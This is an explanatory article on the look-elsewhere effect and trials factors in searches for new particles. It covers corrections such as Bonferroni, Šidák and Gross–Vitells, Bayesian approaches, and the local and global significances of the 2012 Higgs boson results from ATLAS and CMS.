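# The look-elsewhere effect and trials factors in searches for new signals

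## What is the difference between local and global significance?

The look-elsewhere effect is a source of false alarms in scientific searches. When researchers look for a new signal in many places, chance will often produce something striking in one of them. If they calculate its significance as though they had examined only that place, the result will seem stronger than it is. The name comes from particle physics, where researchers typically search for a new particle of unknown mass, but the effect also arises in other fields. *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (2020) lists searches for gravitational waves from merging black holes and neutron stars, and searches for planets around other stars, where astronomers know neither the period nor the phase of a planet's transits.

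Physicists account for the look-elsewhere effect by calculating two significances for the same excess. Local significance measures how surprising the excess would be if they had looked only where it appeared. Global significance measures how surprising it is to find an excess that strong anywhere in the search. Global significance is never higher than local significance, and it can be much lower.

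### From a bump to a p-value

Many heavy particles decay almost as soon as a collision creates them, so a detector records only what they decay into. Physicists use the energies and directions of those products to compute the mass that a parent particle would have had, then plot a histogram of the number of events in each mass bin. Ordinary processes produce a smooth background. A resonance, which is a short-lived particle, would add events near its mass, creating a bump.

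Suppose one bin holds 132 events, more than its neighbours. Whether that is interesting depends on how many events the bin would hold if there were no new particle. The assumption that there is no new particle, and that the data are therefore background only, is the null hypothesis. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) describes how physicists traditionally tested it. They estimated the expected background from the bins on either side of the bump, the "sidebands", and then calculated the probability that background alone would give a bump at least as large.

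Suppose we expect 100 background events, based on the sidebands, and observe 132. Counts of independent random events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, here 10. The probability of observing 132 or more events when 100 are expected is about 0.0013. This is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

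Particle physicists usually restate p-values as a number of standard deviations, or sigma (σ). Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, a set of lectures on searches at the Large Hadron Collider, gives the conversion as

$$Z = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p),$$

where $Z$ is the significance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. In other words, one finds the point on the bell curve that leaves an area $p$ to its right and reads off how far it lies from the centre. The conversion is one-sided, because the search is for a surplus of events and not for a shortage. A p-value of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740, is 3σ, and that is roughly where the bin with 132 events sits. Five sigma is about 1 in 3.5 million, the conventional level for claiming a discovery in particle physics. In medicine and psychology, Cowan notes, researchers commonly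 accept a p-value of 5%, which is only 1.64σ.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which can only be calculated with Bayes' theorem and a prior estimate of how plausible the new particle was. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an account of the Higgs boson discovery for non-specialists, warns against this mistake, but in the same box it describes 5σ as a 1 in 3.5 million chance that a signal "is only caused by statistical fluctuations", which most readers will take to mean the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

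### Why the tallest bump overstates the evidence

The p-value of 0.0013 is correct if the physicist chose that bin before seeing the data, perhaps because a theory predicted a particle of that mass. In most searches, no theory predicts the mass, so the physicist looks along the whole histogram and calculates the probability at the tallest bump. That bin was chosen after seeing the data, because its count was extreme.

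If a histogram has 100 independent bins and contains only background, its most extreme bin will reach roughly 2.5σ about half the time. A bin chosen in advance would reach that level only about once in 150 tries. The 2.5σ is a correct local significance for that one bin, but the physicist wants to know how likely it is that any bin in the histogram would fluctuate that far.

*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) distinguishes local from global p-values by where the fluctuation may occur. The local p-value is the probability of a fluctuation at the observed mass. The global p-value also includes fluctuations at other masses, so it is larger. It is the probability, with background only, of an excess at least as strong as the observed one anywhere in the stated search. Converting the global p-value to sigma gives the global significance.

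The most direct way to find the global p-value is to simulate the experiment. A pseudo-experiment is a simulated dataset that contains only background and is analyzed exactly as the real data are, including the search for the most significant peak. Cowan describes generating many such datasets, fitting a peak of unknown position to each, and recording the significance of the best peak. The global p-value is the fraction of pseudo-experiments whose best peak is at least as significant as the one in the real data. The method works because a chance peak has the same opportunities to appear in each simulated dataset as in the real one.

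In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, a review of the subject, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) simulated background events in 70 bins, with no signal, and scanned the result for a narrow bump. The best candidate had a local significance of 2.1σ, a p-value of less than 2%, but its global p-value was about 0.65. This means that a bump at least as significant should appear somewhere in most datasets that contain only background.

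The trials factor is the ratio of the global p-value to the local one, here nearly 40. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) defines it this way in its equations, but its abstract inverts the ratio. Some authors also use the term for the number of tests. The two usages give nearly the same value when the tests are independent and the p-values are small, but differ otherwise.

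If an event happens once in 3.5 million simulated pseudo-experiments, a physicist needs to run tens of millions of them to see it more than a few times, and the fitting program has to find the largest fluctuation in each one without failing. In simple cases, a formula can replace the simulation.

### The correction for independent places

Let $p$ be the local p-value of the strongest excess, and suppose the search covers $N$ places that fluctuate independently of one another. In any one place, the chance that background stays below the observed level is $1 - p$. The chance that it stays below in all $N$ places is that number multiplied by itself $N$ times. What remains is the chance that at least one place reaches the observed level:

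$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$p_{\text{global}} = Np - \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,p^2 + \dots$$

and when $Np$ is much smaller than one, the first term is all that matters. The global p-value is then simply the local p-value times the number of places. For a 3σ bump and 100 places, the first term is 0.135, the second takes away 0.009, and the answer is 0.126.

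| Local significance | Places | $Np$ | Global p-value | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 10 | 1.35% | 1.3% | 2.2σ |
| 3σ | 100 | 13.5% | 12.6% | 1.1σ |
| 3σ | 1,000 | 135% | 74% | −0.6σ |
| 5σ | 100 | 0.0029% | 0.0029% | 4.0σ |
| 5σ | 1,000 | 0.029% | 0.029% | 3.4σ |

A 3σ bump is still mildly interesting when there are ten places to look. With a hundred places, one background-only search in eight will produce such a bump. With a thousand, about three in four will, and the global significance is negative because a bump of that size is more likely than not. The trials factor for a thousand places is about 550 rather than 1,000 because a probability cannot exceed one.

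Searching the same hundred places lowers the significance of the 3σ bump by almost two sigma but that of the 5σ bump by only one. This is because the tail of the normal curve drops more and more steeply, so a hundredfold change in probability covers a shorter distance far from the centre. One therefore cannot convert a local result to a global one by subtracting a fixed number of sigma, as *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also notes. According to that paper, a global significance of 3σ in a typical search for a peak requires a local significance of about 4σ, which implies a trials factor a little above 40. Factors can be much higher, and the paper gives one of around 300 for a search for gamma-ray lines from galaxy clusters with the Fermi space telescope. A factor of that size would reduce a 4σ excess to about 2.3σ.

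Real places are often not independent. If a physicist slides a window along the histogram in small steps, neighbouring windows share most of their events, and a fluctuation that lifts one lifts the next. The Šidák formula is no longer exact, but $Np$ survives as an upper limit. The probability that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts every overlap more than once. So

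$$p_{\text{global}} \le Np$$

holds for tests with any kind of correlation, and this is the Bonferroni correction. For that reason Grosso and colleagues regard it as the more widely usable of the two, and would keep the Šidák correction for cases where one can justify the assumption of independence.

However, the limit can be very loose. If a physicist tests the same bin a hundred times under a hundred names, the global p-value equals the local one, but Bonferroni multiplies it by 100. The trials factor depends on how many different signals the data can tell apart. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) gives the example of an experiment that only counts events and cannot tell which of several hypothetical particles produced them. Its trials factor is 1 however many particles theorists propose. A search with fine mass resolution has a large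 trials factor. When the mass can take any value in a continuous range, there is no ready-made $N$ to put into either formula, so physicists have to find the trials factor another way.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It arises whenever someone runs many tests, for instance of many drugs, and reports the best result. Both corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. Other methods accept some false positives but limit the false discovery rate, which is their share among the results declared positive.

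### What the correction leaves out

A global p-value accounts only for chance. It depends on a model of the background, and if that model is wrong, the local and global p-values and the corresponding sigma values are wrong too.

A small error in the expected background can change the local significance substantially. The bin with 132 events had a local significance of 3σ with an expected background of 100. If the true background was 110, because the sidebands were a poor guide or the detector was slightly more efficient at that mass than anyone had realised, the same 132 events amount to only 2σ. This drop does not depend on the number of places searched. Simulating more pseudo-experiments would not expose the error, because the physicist generates them from the same incorrect background of 100.

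Errors like this can outweigh the look-elsewhere effect. Lyons considers a 5σ claim in which the main uncertainty is systematic, meaning that it comes from imperfect knowledge of the detector or the background rather than from random variation in the counts. If the physicists underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, the significance falls to 2.5σ and the p-value grows by a factor of about 20,000. Looking in a hundred independent places would have raised the p-value by a factor of 100.

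According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, physicists have often traced spurious resonances to mistakes in modelling the detector or to other systematic effects that they had missed or handled badly. The high 5σ threshold gives some crude protection against such mistakes as well as against chance. Cowan is uneasy about using one threshold for both purposes. He thinks that, with a reasonable look-elsewhere correction, doubt about whether a signal is a fluctuation tends to fade well before 5σ, and that the remaining question is whether the excess is new physics or an undiscovered experimental error.

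## How is the trials factor calculated when a signal could sit at any mass?

The Šidák and Bonferroni formulas require the number of separate places searched, but a continuous range of masses has no such number. Histogram bins are not separate places, because a real particle's bump usually spreads over several of them. Halving the width of every bin would also double the number of bins but leave the chance of a false alarm almost unchanged. In *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016) object to the Bonferroni correction because its result depends on how finely the analyst divides the range.

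The standard method in searches for narrow resonances counts something else, namely how often a curve rises past a chosen level.

### Why the usual theorem does not apply

To test a single mass $m$, a physicist fits the histogram twice, once with background alone and once with a bump added at $m$. The test statistic compares the two fits:

$$q(m) = -2\ln\frac{L(\text{background only})}{L(\text{background plus a signal at } m)}.$$

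Here $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed counts under each best fit. The more the bump improves the fit, the larger $q(m)$ is.

If the physicist chose the mass in advance, there is no signal, and there are enough events, then $q(m)$ behaves like the square of a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. This result is Wilks' theorem, and the distribution of $q(m)$ is called chi-squared with one degree of freedom. The local significance is therefore the square root of $q$, so $q = 9$ corresponds to 3σ and $q = 25$ to 5σ.

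In a scan, the physicist calculates $q(m)$ at many masses and keeps the largest value. Wilks' theorem does not apply to that maximum because it requires every fitted parameter to have a true value under the null hypothesis, and a particle that does not exist has no mass. The best-fit mass falls wherever the background fluctuated most, instead of settling towards a true value as data accumulate. The statistician R. B. Davies analysed this problem in 1977 and 1987. Grosso and colleagues report that in one of his examples, a test that ignored the scan had a nominal false positive rate of 5% but an actual rate of 20.8%.

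Simulation gives the right answer without the theorem, but Gross and Vitells estimate that reaching 5σ takes about ten million pseudo-experiments, each with a full scan. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, ran a simple search over 61 masses on a laptop at about two scans per second. At that rate, ten million scans would take about two months, and a physicist who changed the signal or background model would have to repeat them all.

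### Davies's bound

For a dataset that contains only background, the curve of $q(m)$ against mass rises and falls. An upcrossing is a point where this curve rises through a horizontal line at height $c$, the largest value of $q$ in the real data.

If the curve is above the line anywhere, then either it was already above it at the lowest mass or it crossed it later. The lowest mass is a single fixed point, so the probability of starting above the line is just the local p-value. The probability of at least one upcrossing cannot exceed the average number of upcrossings per dataset, because the average counts a dataset with two upcrossings twice. Writing $U(c)$ for that average, Davies's bound is

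$$p_{\text{global}} \le p_{\text{local}} + U(c).$$

At high levels the bound is almost exact, because upcrossings are so rare that hardly any dataset has more than one. The bound also solves the problem with bins, because calculating $q$ at more masses traces the same curve in more detail. Once the grid is fine enough to show every upcrossing, the number of upcrossings stops changing.

Counting upcrossings at the 5σ level directly would still take millions of simulations. But Davies also worked out how quickly $U(c)$ falls as the level rises. A random curve rises through a level at a rate equal to the probability density of the curve at that level, multiplied by its average upward slope there. For the significance $Z = \sqrt{q}$, the slope does not depend on the height, so only the density matters. The density follows the bell curve, which is proportional to $e^{-Z^2/2}$, or $e^{-c/2}$. For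 any two levels $c_0$ and $c$, therefore,

$$U(c) = U(c_0)\,e^{-(c-c_0)/2}.$$

This holds when the fit has one free signal parameter, the strength of the bump. With $s$ free signal parameters, there is an extra factor of $(c/c_0)^{(s-1)/2}$.

### The Gross–Vitells method

The formula for $U(c)$ gives the rate of decline but not the starting value, which depends on the particular search. Gross and Vitells proposed measuring the starting value at a level so low that almost every simulated dataset crosses it several times.

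1. Generate about 100 pseudo-experiments.
2. In each one, calculate $q(m)$ on a fine grid of masses across the whole search range.
3. Count how many times each curve rises through a low level $c_0$, and average the counts to get $U(c_0)$.
4. Find $c$, the largest value of $q$ in the real data, and multiply $U(c_0)$ by $e^{-(c-c_0)/2}$.
5. Add the local p-value.

With one signal parameter, upcrossings are most frequent just above $q = 0$, which favours a very low $c_0$. But if $c_0$ is too close to zero, the curve can dip below $c_0$ and rise again between two neighbouring grid points, and the count will miss that upcrossing. Gross and Vitells used $c_0 = 0.5$.

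They tested the method on a toy model with masses from 0 to 120 and a Gaussian bump on a smooth background. The bump was wider at higher masses, as in a detector whose resolution worsens with mass. In 100 pseudo-experiments, the curve rose through 0.5 an average of 4.34 ± 0.11 times. Extrapolating to $c = 0$ multiplies this by $e^{0.25}$ and gives 5.58, which they call $\mathcal{N}$ and interpret as the effective number of independent search regions.

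Their fit allowed the signal strength to be negative, so the 4.34 upcrossings include deficits as well as excesses. A physicist interested only in excesses halves both terms of the bound, which leaves the trials factor unchanged. Doing this for three possible excesses gives:

| Local significance | Local p-value | Expected upcrossings | Global p-value | Trials factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
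| 3σ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.10 × 10⁻² | 3.23 × 10⁻² | 24 | 1.85σ |
| 4σ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 | 3.10σ |
| 5σ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 37 | 4.25σ |

About one in 31 background-only datasets would contain a 3σ bump, so such a bump is weak evidence in this search. Almost all of the global p-value comes from the upcrossings.

The uncertainty of 0.11 on the count is about 2.5%, which changes the global significance by only about 0.01σ. Gross and Vitells also simulated about a million datasets and found that the bound matched the true p-values closely at high $c$. Ananiev and Read later rebuilt the toy model and counted an average of 4.307 upcrossings per dataset across a million datasets, so the original 100 datasets had been enough.

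### Why the trials factor grows with significance

If a search covered 37 independent places, the trials factor would be close to 37 for any strong excess. In the toy model, it rises from 24 at 3σ to 37 at 5σ. For strong excesses it is approximately

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\mathcal{N} Z,$$

where $Z$ is the local significance. With $\mathcal{N} = 5.58$, each additional sigma adds about 7.

The factor grows because the physicist does not test each region at one fixed mass, but slides the bump to wherever it fits best. Grosso and colleagues give a short derivation. Suppose that at some fixed mass the significance is $Z$ and its slope is $Z'$. Near a high peak, the curve bends downwards in proportion to its height, so moving to the top of the peak raises $q$ from $Z^2$ to about

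$$Z^2 + \frac{Z'^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the slope. The second term is also the square of a standard normal variable. The best value of $q$ in a region therefore behaves like a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, whereas $q$ at a fixed mass has only one. The probability of a large value falls more slowly with two degrees of freedom than with one, and the ratio between them grows in proportion to $Z$.

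This also means that 5.58 can't be used as the number of places in the Bonferroni formula. That would give a trials factor of 5.58, but the actual factor for a 3σ bump is 24.

The trials factor is larger for stronger excesses, but they still lose fewer sigma, as they do when the places searched are independent. In the table, the 3σ bump drops by 1.15σ and the 5σ bump by 0.75σ.

### Template width and grid spacing

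The trials factor depends mainly on the width of the signal template relative to the range of the scan. Templates at nearby masses overlap, so their significances depend on many of the same events. For a Gaussian template of width $w$, Grosso and colleagues show that the significances at two masses a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/4w^2}$, which is 0.78 at a separation of one width, 0.37 at two and 0.02 at four. A narrower template therefore makes the significance vary faster with mass and produces more upcrossings.

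For a scan of range $\Delta$ with a narrow template, they obtain

$$\text{trials factor} \approx 1 + \kappa\,\frac{\Delta}{w},$$

where $\kappa$ is about 0.93 at 3σ, 1.2 at 4σ and 1.5 at 5σ. Physicists often estimate the trials factor as the range divided by the resolution. According to this formula, their rule of thumb works well at 3σ but gives only about two-thirds of the correct value at 5σ. "Resolution" here has to mean the width of the template and not the width of the bins.

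Two physicists can therefore search the same data over the same range and get different trials factors if they assume different signal widths. The pseudo-experiments contain only background, so they do not depend on the assumed width, but the fits to them do. A wide template averages over many events and barely responds to a narrow fluctuation, so fewer fluctuations look like a signal. If the template is as wide as the whole range, the scan is almost a single test and the trials factor approaches one.

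The simple formula becomes less accurate for wide templates because the background fit can absorb part of a broad bump, and what remains varies more quickly with mass than the original template. In the example that Grosso and colleagues studied, the Gross–Vitells estimates were up to 50% above the formula for some widths. When they included the background fit and the edges of the range in Davies's calculation, its results agreed with the Gross–Vitells estimates to within 4%.

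The same example was used to compare four ways of estimating the trials factor. The range was 50 template widths, each dataset contained 100,000 events, and the excess had $q = 10$, a local significance of 3.2σ. The comparison was repeated with 100 and 350 masses in the scan.

| Method | 100 masses | 350 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of pseudo-experiments that reach $q = 10$ | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Upcrossings counted directly at $q = 10$ | 48.4 | 50.8 |
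| Gross–Vitells, with upcrossings counted at $q = 0.5$ | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Bayer–Seljak, using the width of the observed peak | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| Bonferroni limit, for comparison | 100 | 350 |

The four estimates differ by less than 10%, which would hardly affect the global significance. The Bonferroni limit is twice as large as any of them with 100 masses and about seven times as large with 350.

The first three methods used the same 300,000 pseudo-experiments, and the Gross–Vitells estimate was about twenty times more precise than the other two. On average, background crosses $q = 0.5$ more than four times per dataset but crosses $q = 10$ only about 0.04 times. Since statistical uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of simulations, the Gross–Vitells method would need roughly 1/400 as many simulations for the same precision.

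With 100 masses, the first method gives a slightly lower trials factor than with 350, because a coarser scan misses the tops of some narrow peaks. This is the correct factor for a physicist who tests only those 100 masses. The Gross–Vitells method estimates the factor for a continuous scan, which is about 8% too high for the 100-mass scan.

The error is larger on a very coarse grid. If the masses are further apart than the template width, the tests are nearly independent and the Bonferroni limit is accurate. With $c_0 = 0.5$, the Gross–Vitells method gives about twice the correct factor, because it assumes that the physicist can move the bump to the top of each peak, which is impossible on such a grid.

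Ananiev and Read studied the opposite problem, in which a physicist wants the factor for a continuous scan but counts upcrossings on a coarse grid. The count becomes too low when the grid spacing exceeds about a third of the curve's correlation length. The local significance will also be too low, since the top of the highest peak probably lies between two grid points. They advise placing at least a handful of grid points on each peak. In the example above, the Gross–Vitells estimate was within 5% of its fine-grid value when the spacing was less than about one template width.

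### Searches with more than one unknown

A resonance may have an unknown width as well as an unknown mass, and a neutrino source could be anywhere on the two-dimensional sky. In these cases $q$ is a surface rather than a curve, so there is no single direction in which to count upcrossings.

Vitells and Gross solved this in *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search* (2011) by using the Euler characteristic of the whole region where $q$ is above a given level. *Random field theory-based p-values* (2018), a review of methods for finding active regions in three-dimensional brain scans, explains it as the number of separate pieces, minus the number of handles, plus the number of enclosed voids. In two dimensions, it is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes in them.

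In one dimension there are no holes, and each island is an interval where the curve is above the level. The number of intervals equals the number of upcrossings, plus one if the curve started above the level. The average number of intervals is therefore $p_{\text{local}} + U(c)$, which is Davies's bound.

In two dimensions, the holes disappear at high levels and only the occasional island remains. The average Euler characteristic then nearly equals the probability that the surface reaches that level anywhere. *Testing One Hypothesis Multiple Times* (2018) calls this step a heuristic. The approximation is not a strict bound like Davies's, because holes reduce the Euler characteristic at low levels.

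On a grid, the calculation is simple. Treat every grid point above the level as a vertex, join neighbouring vertices with edges, and count each square of four as a face. The Euler characteristic is

$$\phi = V - E + F,$$

the number of vertices minus edges plus faces. A block of four points has four vertices, four edges and one face, so $\phi = 1$, one island. A ring of eight points around an empty centre has eight vertices, eight edges and no faces, so $\phi = 0$, one island minus one hole.

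For one signal parameter and two scanned dimensions, the average Euler characteristic is

$$E[\phi] = P(\chi^2_1 > c) + e^{-c/2}\left(N_1 + \sqrt{c}\,N_2\right),$$

where $P(\chi^2_1 > c)$ is the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds $c$. The coefficients $N_1$ and $N_2$ depend on the shape of the search region and on how quickly the surface varies. There are two unknowns, so the physicist needs to measure the average at two low levels. Vitells and Gross used levels of 0 and 1, and 20 simulations were enough. At level 0 the formula reduces to $1 + N_1$, which gives $N_1$ directly, and the measurement at level 1 then gives $N_2$. They validated the result for a search with IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole, against 200,000 full pseudo-experiments.

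The new term, with $\sqrt{c}$, makes the trials factor grow roughly as the square of the local significance rather than in proportion to it, because the physicist can now shift the signal in two directions to find the top of a peak.

When the resonance's width is also unknown, the narrowest widths in the scan contribute most of the penalty, because the trials factor is roughly proportional to $1/w$. Grosso and colleagues therefore advise physicists to justify the lower limit on the width, for instance by the detector's resolution, rather than choose it for convenience.

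Algeri and colleagues are less optimistic about searches in many dimensions. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of fits per simulated dataset and makes it more likely that part of the search region has too few background events for the chi-squared distribution to hold. When there are plenty of events, they suggest a method that Pilla and colleagues introduced in 2005, which replaces the simulations with a geometrical calculation.

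Some searches combine continuous and discrete unknowns. In a search for a long-lived particle, physicists may scan the mass continuously but simulate only a few lifetimes, because the detector's efficiency varies so much with lifetime. Neither Davies's bound nor the corrections for separate tests fully cover this case, and Grosso and colleagues list it as an open problem.

### A Bayesian route to the same number

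*The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, by Adrian Bayer and Uroš Seljak, obtains a trials factor without simulating any background. Bayesians compare two hypotheses using the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities of the observed data under each. The signal hypothesis does not specify the mass, so the probability of the data under it is an average over every mass in the range. If only a narrow window of masses fits the data well, the rest of the range contributes almost nothing, which lowers the average. This reduction is often called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, because it penalizes a hypothesis for leaving more possibilities open.

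Suppose that all masses in a range $\Delta$ are equally likely beforehand, and that the data determine the mass of the excess with a precision of $\sigma_m$. The Bayes factor in favour of a signal, leaving aside the signal strength, is approximately

$$B \approx \frac{e^{Z^2/2}}{N_B}, \qquad N_B = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_m}.$$

The numerator increases as the fit improves, and $N_B$ is the penalty. Bayer and Seljak describe $N_B$ as the ratio of prior volume to posterior volume, where the posterior volume measures the range of masses that the data still allow. They identify this ratio with the trials factor.

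In the example from the table, the template width was 0.2 and the range was 10. A 3.2σ peak fixes the mass to within about 0.09, which gives an $N_B$ of about 45, close to the roughly 50 from simulations. The ratio also grows with significance because a stronger peak fixes the mass more precisely, so the data can distinguish more masses.

Bayer and Seljak then use $N_B$ to calculate an ordinary p-value. The physicist finds the highest few peaks in the real data and measures the height and curvature of each. The curvature gives $\sigma_m$, and the global p-value is

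$$p_{\text{global}} \approx 1 - \exp(-N_B\,p_{\text{local}}).$$

This is the Šidák correction for a range divided into infinitely many small regions. The physicist reports the peak with the smallest global p-value. This is usually the highest peak, but a lower, broader peak can have a smaller global p-value because its trials factor is smaller.

Since the estimate depends on the shape of one peak, it varies by about 20% from dataset to dataset. At the discovery level, this changes the global significance by less than 0.1σ. Grosso and colleagues tested the method on background-only datasets and found p-values below 0.05 in 5.1% of them and below 0.01 in 1.0%, almost exactly the expected rates.

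The method's treatment of signal strength is more controversial. A Bayesian would normally average over the strength too, and a wide range of possible strengths would add a second penalty that has no counterpart in the look-elsewhere effect. To avoid this, Bayer and Seljak choose a range that matches the strength they observed. They acknowledge that a pure Bayesian might reject a prior that depends on the data, but argue that theirs is the narrowest one consistent with the measurement. The objection is a reasonable one to treating their Bayes factor as a measure of belief, but it matters less for the p-value, whose false positive rate can be tested directly.

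The method also assumes that the peak is roughly Gaussian and that its width is typical of the whole range, so it would be less accurate for a detector whose resolution changes a lot with mass. In searches for planets passing in front of their stars, the Gaussian approximation is poor, and researchers have calculated the average numerically instead.

In 1987, Davies proposed another way to avoid simulations: add up all the rises and falls of the observed curve and use the total to estimate how quickly it wiggles. A more recent method counts the lower peaks in the real data, assumes they are all noise, and extrapolates from them as Gross and Vitells do. Because a single dataset has a limited number of peaks, the resulting p-value is uncertain by 10–20%.

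### Where the approximations fail

Davies's bound is not useful for weak excesses. In the toy model, the bound for a 1σ excess is 1.85, which cannot be a probability. Grosso and colleagues find that the Gross–Vitells formula overestimates the trials factor below about 2.5σ. This affects the 2.1σ bump described earlier, whose global p-value of 0.65 came from that formula. The 0.65 is closer to the expected number of such bumps per dataset than to the probability of finding at least one. Substituting it for $N_B\,p_{\text{local}}$ in Bayer and Seljak's formula gives about 0.48, so a bump at least that large would appear in about half of background-only datasets.

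Ananiev and Read developed a method that is more accurate for weak and moderate excesses. With enough events, the significance curve is approximately a Gaussian process, meaning its values at any set of masses follow a joint normal distribution. Its mean is zero and its variance is one at every mass, so the physicist only needs to find the correlations between masses.

Ananiev and Read calculate how the significances at different masses are correlated, starting with an artificial dataset in which every bin contains exactly its expected background. They make one copy for each bin, raise that bin by one standard deviation, and calculate the significance curve for each copy. Combining these curves gives the correlations. A computer can then draw random curves with the same correlations and record how often they reach a given height, without fitting any more data. In their example with 61 bins,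 finding the correlations took 23 seconds and drawing ten million curves took another 27.

The same approach also worked well on the Gross–Vitells toy model, giving correlations that differed from those in full simulations by only about 1%. But for very strong excesses, the trials factor no longer matched the simulations. The counts in each bin follow a Poisson distribution, which is lopsided and makes large upward fluctuations more common than a normal distribution would. Increasing the number of background events reduced the discrepancy, as expected.

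Small samples can be a problem for all of these methods, since Wilks' theorem also requires enough events. Algeri and colleagues tested the Gross–Vitells method on simulated datasets of 10 to 500 events, using a 3σ threshold. Its false positive rate never exceeded the intended level, even with 10 events, while the method of Pilla and colleagues produced too many false positives at every sample size. However, a 5σ threshold depends on a much more extreme part of the distribution, where the Gross–Vitells approximation is harder to trust. Ananiev and Read recommend full simulation for small datasets, which are quick to simulate and fit. The Gross–Vitells extrapolation also fails when $q$ does not have a chi-squared distribution at each mass, as is usually the case for test statistics that a machine-learning model learns from the data.

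Sometimes a physicist can use the Bonferroni correction instead of these methods. Algeri and colleagues simulated a search by the Fermi space telescope for gamma rays from dark matter in the Virgo galaxy cluster, testing 80 energies. The local significance was 5.92σ. The global significance was 5.19σ with the Gross–Vitells method and 5.15σ with the Bonferroni correction. With only a few test points, the Bonferroni correction can be less conservative than the Gross–Vitells method.

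They therefore suggest starting with the local p-value, which is the quickest to calculate. If it is not small enough to claim a signal, the global p-value will not be either, and no further calculation is needed. The same is true if the result is still significant after the Bonferroni correction, because that correction overstates the global p-value. Only results that fall between the two need the Gross–Vitells method. This happened in 2,907 of 100,000 simulated datasets with no signal and a threshold of 3σ, and in 44,294 of another 100,000 that contained a signal. The Gross–Vitells calculation took over two minutes per dataset, compared with about one second for the local p-values.

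## How did the correction change the reading of real excesses?

The Higgs boson is the best-documented case. ATLAS and CMS, the collaborations that run the two general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, reported the same excess twice in 2012, first as a hint and then as a discovery. Both times, each collaboration calculated the global significance for more than one range of masses.

### The Higgs boson

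The Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, predicted how a Higgs boson of any given mass would behave, but not what its mass was. In their 2011 data, both collaborations therefore scanned from 110 to 600 GeV. (A gigaelectronvolt, or GeV, is slightly more than the mass of a proton.)

ATLAS reported a hint of the Higgs boson in *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012), with the largest excess at 126 GeV and a local significance of 3.5σ. CMS reported a 3.1σ excess at 124 GeV in *Combined results of searches for the standard model Higgs boson* (2012). In July, after adding data from collisions at higher energy, both experiments announced a new particle, ATLAS in *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012) and CMS in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012).

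| Result | Range (GeV) | Local | Global | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, February | 114–146 | 3.5σ | 2.5σ | 26 |
| ATLAS, February | 110–600 | 3.5σ | 2.2σ | 60 |
| CMS, February | 110–145 | 3.1σ | 2.1σ | 18 |
| CMS, February | 110–600 | 3.1σ | 1.5σ | 70 |
| ATLAS, July | 110–150 | 5.9σ | 5.3σ | 34 |
| ATLAS, July | 110–600 | 5.9σ | 5.1σ | 100 |
| CMS, July | 115–130 | 5.0σ | 4.6σ | 7 |
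| CMS, July | 110–145 | 5.0σ | 4.5σ | 12 |

The last column is the ratio of the p-values. Most of the p-values come from significances rounded to one decimal place, so the ratios are approximate, and the two for CMS in July could be off by 50% or more.

ATLAS chose 114–146 GeV for its narrow range in February because earlier searches had not excluded a Higgs boson there at 99% confidence. Whether a search should count masses that others have excluded is disputed, but the choice made little difference here. The full range is 15 times as wide, yet using it only raised the trials factor from 26 to 60.

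Most of the separate places where a fluctuation could appear in the CMS Higgs search were at low masses. CMS tested 183 masses, in steps of 0.5 GeV at the low end, where it could measure the mass of a decaying particle very precisely. At the high end it used steps of 20 GeV, because a heavy Higgs boson would decay so quickly that its bump would be very broad. A 100 GeV interval at the top of the range therefore offers far fewer chances for a fluctuation than one at the bottom.

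#### What the hints were worth in February

A global significance of 2.2σ means that about one background-only search in 70 would produce an excess as strong as the one ATLAS saw. For CMS, over the same range, the figure was about one in 15. Neither result would have persuaded many physicists, and CMS concluded that it needed more data to establish where the excess came from.

The excesses in individual channels were weaker still. In ATLAS, the excess in decays to two photons was 2.8σ locally, but background alone would produce one at least that large somewhere between 110 and 150 GeV about 7% of the time. The excess in decays to four electrons or muons was 2.1σ locally, with a global p-value of about 30%. The combined result was stronger because both channels had an excess at the same mass.

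The same datasets also contained fluctuations that did not turn out to be signals. ATLAS found fewer events than expected at some high masses, a deficit of about 2.5σ locally, and estimated a 30% chance of such a deficit somewhere in the range. CMS had a second narrow peak at 119.5 GeV, which came from three four-lepton events. By July, CMS had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson from 110 to 121.5 GeV at 95% confidence, so that peak was almost certainly due to chance. In February, no statistical method could have identified with confidence which of the two CMS peaks was real.

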